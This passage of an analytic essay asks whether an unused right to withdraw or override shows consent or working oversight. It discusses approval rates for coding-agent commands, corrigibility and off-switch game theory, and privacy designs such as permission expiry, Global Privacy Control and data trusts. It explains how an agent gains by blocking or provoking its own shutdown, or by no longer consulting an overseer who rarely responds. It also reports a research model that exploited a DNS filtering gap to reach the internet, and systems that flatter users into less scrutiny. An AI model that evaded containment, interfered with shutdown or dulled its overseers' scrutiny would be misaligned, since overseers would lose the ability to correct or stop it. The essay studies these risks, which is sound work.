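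His second objection is about legitimacy. A human reviewer makes a doubtful system look safe enough to adopt, then takes the blame when it fails. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, a provider that answers a complaint about AI training by saying that the user could have opted out shifts responsibility to the person with the least influence over how the system works.

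Green seems slightly too pessimistic about the evidence. He mentions the Allegheny result but gives it little weight, and in several experiments experts doing their normal work have done better than his general conclusion would suggest. But his remedy doesn't depend on that pessimism. He wants a government agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. The share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers catch would be good evidence that oversight works, but an override rate would not.

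### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer. For a long time, it asked for approval by default before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them.

The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that rejection rates depend heavily on what users are asked to approve. A plan describes the whole task while it is still easy to change, whereas a request to run one command interrupts someone who wants to get on with the work. A plan also gives the user more to disagree with, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully.

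To test whether reviewers were paying attention, Anthropic paid for 1,053 professional testers to use the agent in a practice environment and inserted an obviously dangerous command into one request partway through each session. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may be because people who click quickly see more requests, so they make up more of the later group.

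The testers weren't protecting their own files, so programmers at work might do better. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, although not for what. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was promoting auto mode, an automatic check that lets the agent work longer without a person. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Dividing the 3% by the 13.6% does not give a sound estimate of how often the agent does something dangerous. The result, 22%, is far too high for an agent whose requests are mostly routine. Users must reject many harmless commands for other reasons, perhaps because they want the work done differently. The method works for the bank only because a reviewer who overrules a credit decision thinks it is wrong.

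Many programmers had already stopped reviewing every command. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for a common type of command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, the agent goes back to asking the user about each action only after the check has blocked it three times in a row or twenty times in a session.

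Switching to the automatic check is probably safer for users who used to click without reading, but careful users may lose something. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. It called the switch "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. In many of the misses, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the work's history.

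### Watching instead of approving

People who stop approving each step may still be supervising in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, using data from before auto mode became the default. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, but after about 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

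In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says these users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled, but only to 9% of turns.

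The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of monitoring than it looks. A user who is asked to approve every command can stop the agent by refusing one, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once she turns off the approval requests, she can only stop it mid-task by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if she paid no more attention than before. Experienced users are also a selected group, because people who disliked the agent probably quit long before their 750th session.

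Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that many interruptions are ordinary collaboration. According to the model that Anthropic used to classify interruptions, users were supplying missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of oversight in scientific settings, treats steering an agent as a separate practice from monitoring it in real time or auditing its work afterward. A user who is very good at steering an agent toward working code may still not notice that it has copied a password.

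Watching works best when mistakes develop slowly and are visible on the screen. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to intervene. The longest ran for over 45 minutes, and few people watch a screen for that long. Some actions can't be undone by the time anyone sees them. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But an agent that takes hundreds of actions a day could still take several irreversible ones. Jenkins and colleagues add that an agent may describe its own work confidently, which encourages automation bias in anyone who relies on that description instead of checking the work.

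Anthropic hasn't published a catch rate for people who watch actions instead of approving them. An experiment could measure it as before, by making a harmless action look dangerous partway through an automatic session and recording whether the user interrupts. Until then, we can't tell from the 9% whether experienced users have become better supervisors or have fewer ways to say no.

The subscriber with the personal agent is in much the same position as these programmers, except that he may not be watching at all. With his permission, his provider could add a fictitious purchase to his activity log and see whether he queries it within a week. If most subscribers queried the purchase, their failure to disconnect the agent would be fairly good evidence that they had seen no serious mistakes in their logs. The test still wouldn't show whether they would notice a message the agent had sent but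 never logged.

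## What does a seldom-used off-switch mean for corrigible AI?

A bank's reviewer can stop one credit decision at a time, but the people who can shut down or retrain an AI system have power over everything it does. If they seldom use that power, their inaction is as ambiguous as the reviewer's. An off-switch raises another problem because a capable system might affect whether anyone presses it and whether pressing it works.

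### What a corrigible system has to do

The usual starting point is a definition by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside, which includes at least the following:

- It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
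- It repairs safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

All of these describe how the system responds to correction, so it doesn't matter how often anyone corrects it. A system may be perfectly corrigible even if its programmers have never had to correct it. Restarting a system every week doesn't show that it is corrigible, since it may comply only because it can't resist.

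Soares and colleagues expected that capable systems would normally resist being shut down or given a different goal. An agent that maximizes a fixed goal will usually achieve less of it if either happens, so it has a reason to prevent both. It has this reason even if it works out that its programmers meant to give it another goal.

Rewarding an agent for shutting down when someone presses the button can give it a reason to prevent the press or to cause it, depending on the size of the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent expects 10 units of reward from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, and that there is a 20% chance that the programmers will press the button. Preventing this would gain the agent 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 units, so it would be worth giving up as much as 1.6 units to deceive them or block the button. If shutting down were worth 30 units instead, the agent would gain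 by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming on purpose. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise in general. In their simple example, the problems disappear only if the two outcomes are worth the same to the agent, which makes it indifferent to the button.

The same arithmetic suggests that a record without interference is weak evidence that an agent is safe. If the chance of a button press is 0.1% rather than 20%, the agent gains only 0.008 units by preventing it. An agent with the wrong incentives might therefore leave the button alone for years and interfere only when its programmers were about to press it.

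Indifference isn't a full solution either, because an agent that gains nothing from a working button has no reason to repair a broken one. A button that nobody presses can stay broken for a long time. Soares and colleagues also wanted the agent to build only successors that obey shutdown commands, and to do its job well otherwise. As of 2015, they knew of no design that met all their conditions.

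### Why a machine might wait for approval

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a machine would have a reason to keep its off-switch working, rather than trying to make it indifferent to the switch. Their machine tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to stop it.

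Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, and let switching off be worth 0. The human knows whether *U* is positive but can't write down all her preferences in advance. If E stands for the average over everything the machine thinks possible, acting at once is worth E[U]. Waiting is worth E[max(U,0)], because she lets good actions through and replaces bad ones with 0. In every possible case max(U,0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0, so:

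E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the machine thinks an action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 9 on average, because the human stops the action when it would do harm. The machine therefore gains 5 by waiting, even though it is fairly confident that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

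The result depends on both the machine's uncertainty and the human's competence. A machine that is certain of *U* gains no information by deferring to the human, and if it also expects her to make mistakes, it does better by bypassing her. Sometimes we would want it to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off-switch to a toddler traveling alone.

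Designers can't solve the problem by making machines as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want will have trouble picking an action worth proposing. In the simulations, too much uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but reduced the value the machine produced, and the loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from.

### When the human seldom responds

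The human in the basic game always looks at the proposal. Suppose instead that she stops a harmful action only with probability *s*, never stops a good one, and lets the action go ahead if she does nothing. Waiting is then worth:

E[U] + s × E[max(−U,0)]

The last part is the harm she would prevent by always responding, multiplied by the chance that she responds. If E[U] is positive, the machine's best alternative to waiting is to act at once, which is worth E[U], so the gain from waiting is s × E[max(−U,0)]. In the example, the average harm she could prevent is 0.1 × 50 = 5. The last column of the table is for a delay that reduces the payoff by 0.2 units, or 2% of what a good action is worth.

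| Chance that she stops a harmful action (*s*) | Gain from waiting | Gain after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.1 | −0.1 |

At 2%, a machine built entirely to serve this human would do better to stop asking her, even though the action is as dangerous as before and she would still object to it if she looked.

Mistaken interventions make this worse. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a human who may stop good actions as well as miss bad ones. If she stops 2% of both the harmful and the good actions in the example, she prevents harm worth 0.1 but loses benefits worth 0.18. Waiting then leaves the machine 0.08 worse off, even if the delay itself has no downside. Because she stops good and bad actions at the same rate, her interventions carry no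 information about whether an action is good.

One might reverse the default so that nothing happens unless she says yes. If she approves good proposals with probability *s* and never approves bad ones, waiting is worth 9*s*. Acting at once is still worth 4, so waiting is better only if *s* is above 44%. This default protects her when she isn't looking, but it gives the machine in the game a much stronger reason to act without her approval. She would need either a barrier the machine can't get past or a machine whose deference doesn't depend on this calculation.

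The two approaches to corrigibility differ on this point. A system that meets the requirements of Soares and colleagues does not interfere with the switch, whether *s* is 2% or 90%. In the off-switch game, the machine defers because it expects the human's decision to be useful, so it stops deferring when that expectation falls. A defender of the game can reply that deferring to an overseer who never looks achieves little, just as people would not want a car to obey a toddler.

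But the machine may be wrong about when it needs help. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that tries to maximize people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about the wrong thing, because the programmers were mistaken in what they told it to find out. An overseer who seldom looks is the most likely to miss a mistake like that, and the machine also has the least reason to consult her. For a powerful system, I would put more weight on deference that persists even when *s* is low.

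Today's language models don't make such calculations before each action, but training could have a similar effect. If training penalizes delay and overseers rarely object, a model that seldom asks overseers first will tend to score better than one that often does.

### What a machine can learn from silence

A machine that waits and hears nothing might treat the silence as approval. As with silent users, this is justified only if *s* is high. In the example, the action has a 10% chance of being harmful. If the human always responds to harmful actions, her silence reduces that chance to zero. If she responds to half of them, her silence reduces it to 5.3%, and if she responds to 2% of them, only to 9.8%.

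Over 1,000 different actions of this kind, about 100 would be harmful. She would stop two of them, and the other 98 would go ahead. A machine that wrongly assumed she checked everything would count all 998 actions she didn't stop as good. It would become more confident with each one, and so have less reason to ask next time.

Repeated silence is stronger evidence that an action is harmless only if the overseer has a fresh chance of noticing harm each time. If a machine repeated the same action 100 times and she had an independent 2% chance of catching a harmful one each time, her silence throughout would lower the probability that the action is harmful from 10% to about 1.5%. But as with forgotten subscriptions, the chances are rarely independent, so 100 silences may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

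Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about *U*. They acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, gather information from those sources and then decide for itself. The machine has more incentive to do this when it can learn less from the human.

### How the chance of a response falls

For an off-switch to prevent harm, someone has to notice the problem and decide to stop the system, and the stop has to work. If the chances of these three steps are 60%, 50% and 90%, *s* is 27%. Each chance can fall over time even if nobody removes the switch.

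People notice less as they lose skill, so a company whose staff no longer write software will find it harder to recognize a bad change to its code. An off-switch that met Rost's condition of roughly comparable understanding when the company installed it might no longer meet that condition five years later, either because the system improved or because the staff forgot how to do the work.

Depending on an AI system can change whether it makes sense to switch it off. The off-switch game gives switching off a value of 0, but suppose a hospital lets an AI system run its schedules and then dismisses the people who used to do it. Switching the system off might now have a value of −20. A sensible manager would then tolerate a fault that gave keeping it on a value of −15, although she would have switched it off over the same fault while the old staff were still there. Her inaction would be a reasonable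 choice between bad options, so it would not show that she was satisfied with the system.

People can also become attached to a system. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users liked for its warm manner, with GPT-5. Users protested, some as if they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some users protested again.

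No emergency prompted OpenAI to replace GPT-4o in 2025, so the reversal doesn't show how the company would have responded to protests if the model had been dangerous. The protesters were also self-selected, and many may simply have found the old model better for their work. Still, OpenAI restored the model because users wanted it back. Users' attachment can therefore make a developer less likely to use its own off-switch, as well as making users less likely to leave.

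A system could also influence its overseers directly. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Without the condition on influence, a system could be ready to obey any shutdown order and still make sure that none came, for example by giving reassuring accounts of its work. The influence need not be deliberate. A user who enjoys flattery has less reason to look for faults, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

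Penalizing manipulation may not be enough to prevent it. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would also have a reason to look for forms of influence that the penalty doesn't cover. They would rather build a system that never looks for them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern to whole societies. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI systems replace human labor and judgment, that need weakens, and so do formal powers such as voting or refusing to buy something. Losses in one area can spread to others, for example when companies that depend little on workers use their wealth to influence the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control this way even if no AI system seized power or refused to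 shut down.

Critics reply that people would have AI systems of their own. A voter or shareholder with a capable and loyal assistant could ask it to warn her that she was losing influence and to suggest what to do. She would still hold her vote or her shares, and might use them better than before. This is a good answer for someone who has such an assistant and can act alone, but a weaker one where acting alone would put someone at a disadvantage, as it would a company that gave up AI while its competitors kept it. The assistant would also have to advise her honestly about whether to depend on it less, even though its provider might lose a customer as a result. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and has no measurements to show how quickly any of this would happen, but it does give a reason to expect *s* to fall as AI improves, unless people make an effort to keep it up.

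### A switch that OpenAI used

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* takes both dates from OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

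The pause is better evidence of control than a year without one would have been. OpenAI stopped work that was valuable to it. Besides the training run in which the problem occurred, TechSpot reports, the pause covered running the most capable models with tools. The company decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new training run with additional alignment work.

But the first attempt to stop the model, an automatic shutdown, failed. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under a procedure OpenAI had announced in August, staff must pause a run immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. The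 September run continued for about two hours past that limit.

Nothing in TechSpot's account suggests that the model resisted the shutdown. The fault apparently lay in OpenAI's equipment, and if the company had never needed the automatic shutdown, it might still believe the shutdown worked. The model does seem to have failed a different part of the definition of corrigibility. It had found a hole in a safety measure and used it, whereas a corrigible system would have reported it.

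OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the control system itself goes down. A person or an automatic monitor must still initiate the intervention, so the system makes a stop more likely to work but doesn't help anyone notice a problem. EconoTimes reports that monitors track all activity by OpenAI's most advanced research models and automatically pause the work if one reaches the internet. A model that did something harmful without going online would have to trigger some other alarm.

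OpenAI has also proposed changing what happens when nobody objects. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior.) Under such a rule, a run would need a positive argument to continue. OpenAI calls full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration.

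### Who holds the switch?

The subscriber can disconnect his agent and the woman in Lyon can object, but the underlying models keep running for everyone else. Neither could have done anything about OpenAI's research model in September, because it was running inside the company. A customer who canceled his subscription would only have reduced OpenAI's revenue slightly.

Conversely, OpenAI didn't need its users' agreement to pause training, and pausing would have been right even if every user had wanted training to continue. A developer's power to stop a system and a user's power to leave it therefore need separate evidence. The subscriber may find it hard to disconnect his agent even if OpenAI's off-switch works, and his contentment is not evidence that it does.

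Rost requires that identifiable human institutions hold the power to override or dissolve an AI system with governing authority, and that shutdown be technically guaranteed as well as legally permitted. The test is also useful for existing developers. OpenAI is identifiable, but it decides for itself when a problem is serious enough to justify stopping. It would also bear much of the loss from a pause, while other people may be harmed if it carries on.

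Governments can try to change that balance. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped testing environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards. If the state wins, a judge could have some say over how OpenAI runs its models. The people affected still couldn't shut the models off themselves, but they would no longer depend entirely on OpenAI's willingness to do so.

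### The reasons developers give

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave, and both companies expect the models to accept human oversight. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to generally put safety first when its aims conflict, where safety means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic asks for this because training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. The constitution gives Anthropic the final say because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude's training and oversight, not because of any claim to special wisdom.

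In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values. The most basic is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's models should serve what people value, within firm limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value.

Neither company bases its authority to correct a model on users' continued consent. OpenAI gives users' wishes a larger role than the other company does, but they mainly determine what the model does on a user's behalf. When the subscriber asks for a hotel room, his request is a reason for the agent to book one. OpenAI's authority to retrain the model or switch it off doesn't rest on his not having canceled his subscription.

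Anthropic's argument from error is sounder than an appeal to consent would be. It would hold even if every user were happy, since they could all miss a flaw in the model. However, it shows only that some competent human should be able to correct Claude. Anthropic holds this power because the law currently makes it responsible, but that doesn't show whether people affected by Claude have a fair say in how the company uses the power.

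The constitution's emphasis on the current phase also implies that the priority on oversight could change once people have better grounds for trusting a model's values. A long period in which nobody needed to stop Claude would be poor grounds for that trust, because a model with flawed values could also have not interfered with the off-switch while nobody was about to use it.

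## Which designs would make the right to withdraw count for more?

Designers can make an unused right to withdraw count for more by changing what happens when people do nothing, reducing the number of times they have to act, or letting someone else act for them. Most proposals do one of these, and each leaves some weaknesses unresolved.

| Design | Weakness it mainly addresses | State of the evidence | Main cost |
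|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions that expire | Inattention | In use on a vast number of phones, with few published results | Useful services stop |
| Active choice | Inattention and delay | A good natural experiment in pensions | Everyone has to decide |
| One signal to many companies | Friction | Legal force in some US states, patchy compliance | One blunt setting for everything |
| Representatives | Ignorance, lack of collective force | Thin | Someone has to supervise them |
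| A random sample that sets the default | Ignorance, inattention | Untried as a binding rule | A minority gets a default it dislikes |
| Published rates | Failed execution | Early steps in California | Companies may manage the number |

### Permissions that expire

If a person doesn't use an app for a few months, Google's Android phone software withdraws the permissions she granted the app through on-screen prompts, such as access to her location or camera (Visontay and Jiang, 2021, *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*). The feature arrived with Android 11, and in December 2021 Google began extending it to phones with versions as old as Android 6. It is on by default for apps built for Android 11 or later.

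9to5Google puts the period at three months or more. Google told The Register (2021) that it had deliberately kept the figure vague so that nobody could game the system. A developer who knew the exact deadline could have the app send users a tempting notification the day before.

This design addresses inattention without asking users anything. A user who still wants the app can grant the permission again when she next opens it, and one who has forgotten the app won't miss the permission. Visontay and Jiang don't say how many permissions Android removed or how many people restored them, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

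The same rule would cover a subscriber who tried an AI agent for a month and left his mail connected, but only if the time limit runs from his last contact with the agent. It may still read his mail every night even though he hasn't opened the agent since spring. If that activity counted as use, the permission would never expire.

Android has this difficulty with apps that work in the background, such as a child safety app that needs the phone's location, so it lets developers ask users to turn off the permission reset. Every agent provider would have a reason to ask for the same exemption on the first day, when the user is most enthusiastic, and expiry would then protect hardly anyone. An exemption that expired after a year would be harder to exploit.

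Expiry can also do damage. If the subscriber's agent pays his electricity bill and its permission lapses unnoticed, he learns of the lapse only when the electricity company contacts him about the unpaid bill. The provider should at least warn him before the permission expires. According to the Android Open Source Project, Android notifies people about unused apps it has put into hibernation, a stronger restriction introduced in Android 12.

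### The cost of asking again

A stricter rule would make every permission expire, used or not, unless the person who granted it renewed it. If the subscriber had granted 40 permissions and had to renew each one every quarter, he would get 160 prompts a year, or about three a week. At 15 seconds each, they would take only 40 minutes a year, so time isn't the main problem.

But he would probably stop reading the prompts. In Anthropic's test with a dangerous command, testers who had already seen 50 or more requests were much less likely to refuse it. The subscriber would reach 50 in under four months. His prompts would be spread out, unlike theirs, so he might stay more alert, but he would also be answering the same 40 questions repeatedly. If he clicked "renew" every time without reading, his provider would hold 160 records of apparent express consent. Those records would be no better evidence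 of his wishes than his silence was, and they would be harder to challenge.

In *Beyond the EULA*, Hutton and Henderson (2017) describe a trade-off between the burden of consent and its accuracy. Burden is the time and mental effort that consent takes, and accuracy is how well the result matches what the person expects. A single form at the start takes little effort, but nobody can tell how accurate it is. Asking about every item of data is more accurate but wears people out.

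Hutton and Henderson tested a compromise on people deciding which of their Facebook data researchers could use. The software asked questions until it could tell whether a person's answers followed the prevailing norm, and if they did, it stopped asking and filled in the rest. For 27.7% of participants, this kept accuracy at 96.5% and cut the burden by an average of 41.1%. People with unusual preferences still had to answer the questions one by one. The method is a sensible way to predict what people want, but they haven't given permission for the answers to questions they never saw.

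Asking for consent again when something changes would be better than asking on a fixed schedule. If five of the subscriber's 40 permissions widened during the year, he would get five prompts instead of 160, and permissions he no longer used would lapse without a prompt. Providers would be tempted to call every change minor, so a regulator or standards body would have to define which changes require new consent.

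### Making people choose

Active choice removes the default, so a person has to say yes or no. The best evidence comes from an American financial company that used it by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the retirement plan. The company then moved to a telephone system in which employees who did nothing stayed out of the plan.

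*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) compared people hired in the first seven months of 1997 with those hired in the same months of 1998.

| Time since hiring | Enrollment with active choice, compared with having to sign up |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 69% against 41% |
| 24 months | 17 points higher |
| 42 months | 5 points higher |

Most of the gap eventually closed, which suggests that many of the employees who had to telephone wanted to join but took years to do so. Those who had to choose early didn't seem to choose carelessly, because they picked, on average, savings rates close to those that similar colleagues reached after 30 months.

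This wasn't a randomized trial, and the company changed other features of the plan at the same time. Carroll and colleagues think those changes made the plan more attractive, in which case the true effect of active choice was larger than the measured one. The form also had advantages that a website would lack, because it came in a packet with legally required documents and the personnel department followed up with people who forgot it. Only 5% failed to return it, and the company treated them as having declined, though it didn't advertise that default.

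Carroll and colleagues also modeled when each system serves people best. Active choice works better if people tend to procrastinate and their needs differ widely. A default works better if the same option would suit most people, or if people don't understand the subject well enough to choose. The researchers would therefore use active choice for how much to save and a default for how to invest the savings.

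Under the model, the best design for Meta depends on what users want. Most German users in the 2025 survey said they opposed AI training, which favors leaving their posts out unless they agree. If the survey misjudged them and opinion is divided, active choice looks better. Meta's current default would be right if nearly everyone were content with the training.

Under active choice, a person who says yes has given permission, an advantage the model doesn't include. The drawback is that everybody has to decide, including people who don't care. That is tolerable once per job, but not when thousands of websites each require an answer, as with cookie banners.

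### One signal to many companies

Global Privacy Control (GPC) lets a person turn on a setting once and have her browser signal every site she visits not to sell or share her personal information. It addresses friction, as California's single deletion form does for data brokers. According to Kim and Grenda (2026), technologists developed GPC in October 2020, two months after California adopted its first rules for such signals.

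Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2025) recount in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* how most major browsers adopted an earlier signal, Do Not Track, which advertisers largely ignored because no law required them to obey it. Advertisers also complained that Microsoft had switched it on by default in Internet Explorer, so that it expressed Microsoft's wishes and not the user's. That complaint is fair, but it applies equally to a website that tracks everyone who hasn't objected.

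GPC is legally binding in several places. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026) counts at least a dozen US states that require companies to honor such signals. In California, a company has up to 15 business days to stop selling and sharing data linked to the user's browser and, if she is logged in, to her account. The signal overrides a conflicting setting on the company's own site, although the company may ask her to make an exception. California's settlements with Sephora, Healthline and Disney involved GPC.

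Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who use it. A technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Markup that the browser extensions for it weren't widely used (*Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse*, 2025). *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, calls adoption slow and notes that Chrome added support only in 2026. Use should rise after January 1, when California's requirement for browsers takes effect.

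Compliance is a bigger worry. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) cites a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites in which Google ignored the GPC signal in 86% of cases. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) found only 64 American bank websites that respected the signal, while 1,454 banks allowed cookies from other companies. Some of those banks may have had no duty to honor it. In *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025), turning GPC on cut a stubborn class of tracking cookies by about 30%. Also rejecting cookies in the banner reduced them further on later visits, but about 12 per site remained.

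On December 4, 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would make companies honor the signal before they load the trackers used to sell or share data. The public can comment until January 20.

GPC would do little for the woman in Lyon because it concerns selling and sharing data, mainly for advertising, whereas Meta trains its own models on posts it already holds. She would need a separate signal for AI training and a law requiring Meta to obey it.

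A browser can send a user's preference with every request, but preferences are harder to pass on when AI agents share data. An agent may send data to a travel agent's software, which passes it on to a hotel's, while the user typically knows only about the first (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*). The researchers propose building preferences into the protocols that agents use to communicate, and wrote eight prototypes to show this is feasible. Of the 22 technology companies they audited, 16 already use the same protocol for connecting agents to tools, so changing it could reach many products. The prototypes don't show that a company receiving the preference would obey it, and the history of Do Not Track suggests that many wouldn't without a legal duty.

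### Someone to act for you

A signal still works one person at a time. Representatives can act for many people at once, and they may know things that individual users don't.

In the EU, a 2020 directive lets approved organizations sue on behalf of consumers, including over breaches of the GDPR. They can seek an order to stop a practice without any consumer having to join the case. When they seek compensation, each country decides whether consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out.

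How much a company stands to lose depends on whether people have to join the case or are included unless they leave. Take the earlier example of a service with 100 million users that gains €50 million from a harmful change, and suppose a court awards €10 to each person in the case. If people have to join and 1% do, the company pays €10 million and still comes out ahead. If everyone is included unless they leave, and nobody does, it pays €1 billion. Including people by default also relies on silence, since most of them never asked anyone to sue. But they get a payment and give up little, so the organization bringing the case needs much less from them than a company that wants their data does.

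California lets residents appoint an authorized agent, a person or company that sends privacy requests for them. A data trust would go further by having a trustee manage its members' data, with a legal duty to act in their interest. The trustee could object on behalf of all members at once and bargain over terms. Meta would be more likely to meet with a trustee for ten million Instagram users than with the woman in Lyon. But few data trusts operate, so there is little evidence about how well they would bargain. Someone would also have to monitor the trustee, and members who never read Meta's notices may not read the trustee's reports either.

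An AI privacy assistant can represent people for less money than a human can. *SoK* (Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner, 2025) reviewed 39 papers on assistants that help people make privacy decisions. Only 16 papers tested the assistant on users, and 12 of those tests were of low or very low quality. Two of the assistants let people revoke a decision, and none dealt with consent. The review mostly covers work up to 2023, before today's agents, which can find and fill in forms that older systems couldn't.

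Under European law, an assistant could refuse on its owner's behalf even where it couldn't agree. Morel and colleagues explain that consent can't be fully automated because it requires a person's own affirmative act. But Article 21 of the GDPR expressly allows people to object by automated means.

However, delegating revocation to another AI is circular. If the subscriber doesn't check his agent, he probably won't check the assistant that watches it, and his failure to dismiss the assistant will prove as little as his failure to disconnect the agent. An assistant that learns from his past behavior may also learn that he never revokes anything. Morel and colleagues warn that data on past behavior can create a feedback loop that repeats the same decisions.

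The arrangement can still help. Suppose he would notice 5% of serious faults in his agent, and an assistant would notice 60%. If their misses were independent, together they would notice 62% (1 − 0.95 × 0.4). An assistant from the same provider, or built on the same model, would tend to miss the same faults, so the real figure would be lower. The safest version comes from a different company and can only reduce permissions, so its mistakes cause inconvenience but don't reduce privacy. Someone other than the subscriber also has to test the assistant, for example with planted errors like those for human reviewers.

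### Letting a random sample set the default

A company that asks a random sample of its users to choose, instead of counting their silence, can manage with 1,000 people. It should also give them a week or two to think and ask questions. For a share near one half, the standard margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

The size of the platform hardly matters. Paying 1,000 participants €50 each for their time would cost €50,000. Using a sample would remove most of the ignorance and inattention that make silence hard to interpret, because participants would know about the choice and have a reason to think about it.

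To give users power as well as a voice, the company would commit in advance to follow the result. It might promise that if more than half of the sample chose to keep their data out of training, everyone's data would stay out unless they opted in. If the result were too close to call, the company could require every user to choose. No major AI company appears to have made such a commitment.

The margin of error assumes that everyone answers. If only 400 of the 1,000 answer and 240 of them want out, that is 60% of respondents, but the share of the full sample could be anywhere from 24% to 84%, depending on what the other 600 want. Paying participants and following up with them is therefore worth more than inviting more people. An independent body should write the explanation, since a company could otherwise get the answer it wanted by describing only the benefits.

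Consulting a sample of people makes the default a better guess about what people want, but the sample can't consent for anyone else, so those who disagree still need an easy way to choose differently. For AI agents, the sample should also include people who deal with an agent but don't subscribe to it, such as a subscriber's colleagues.

### Publishing what happens to requests

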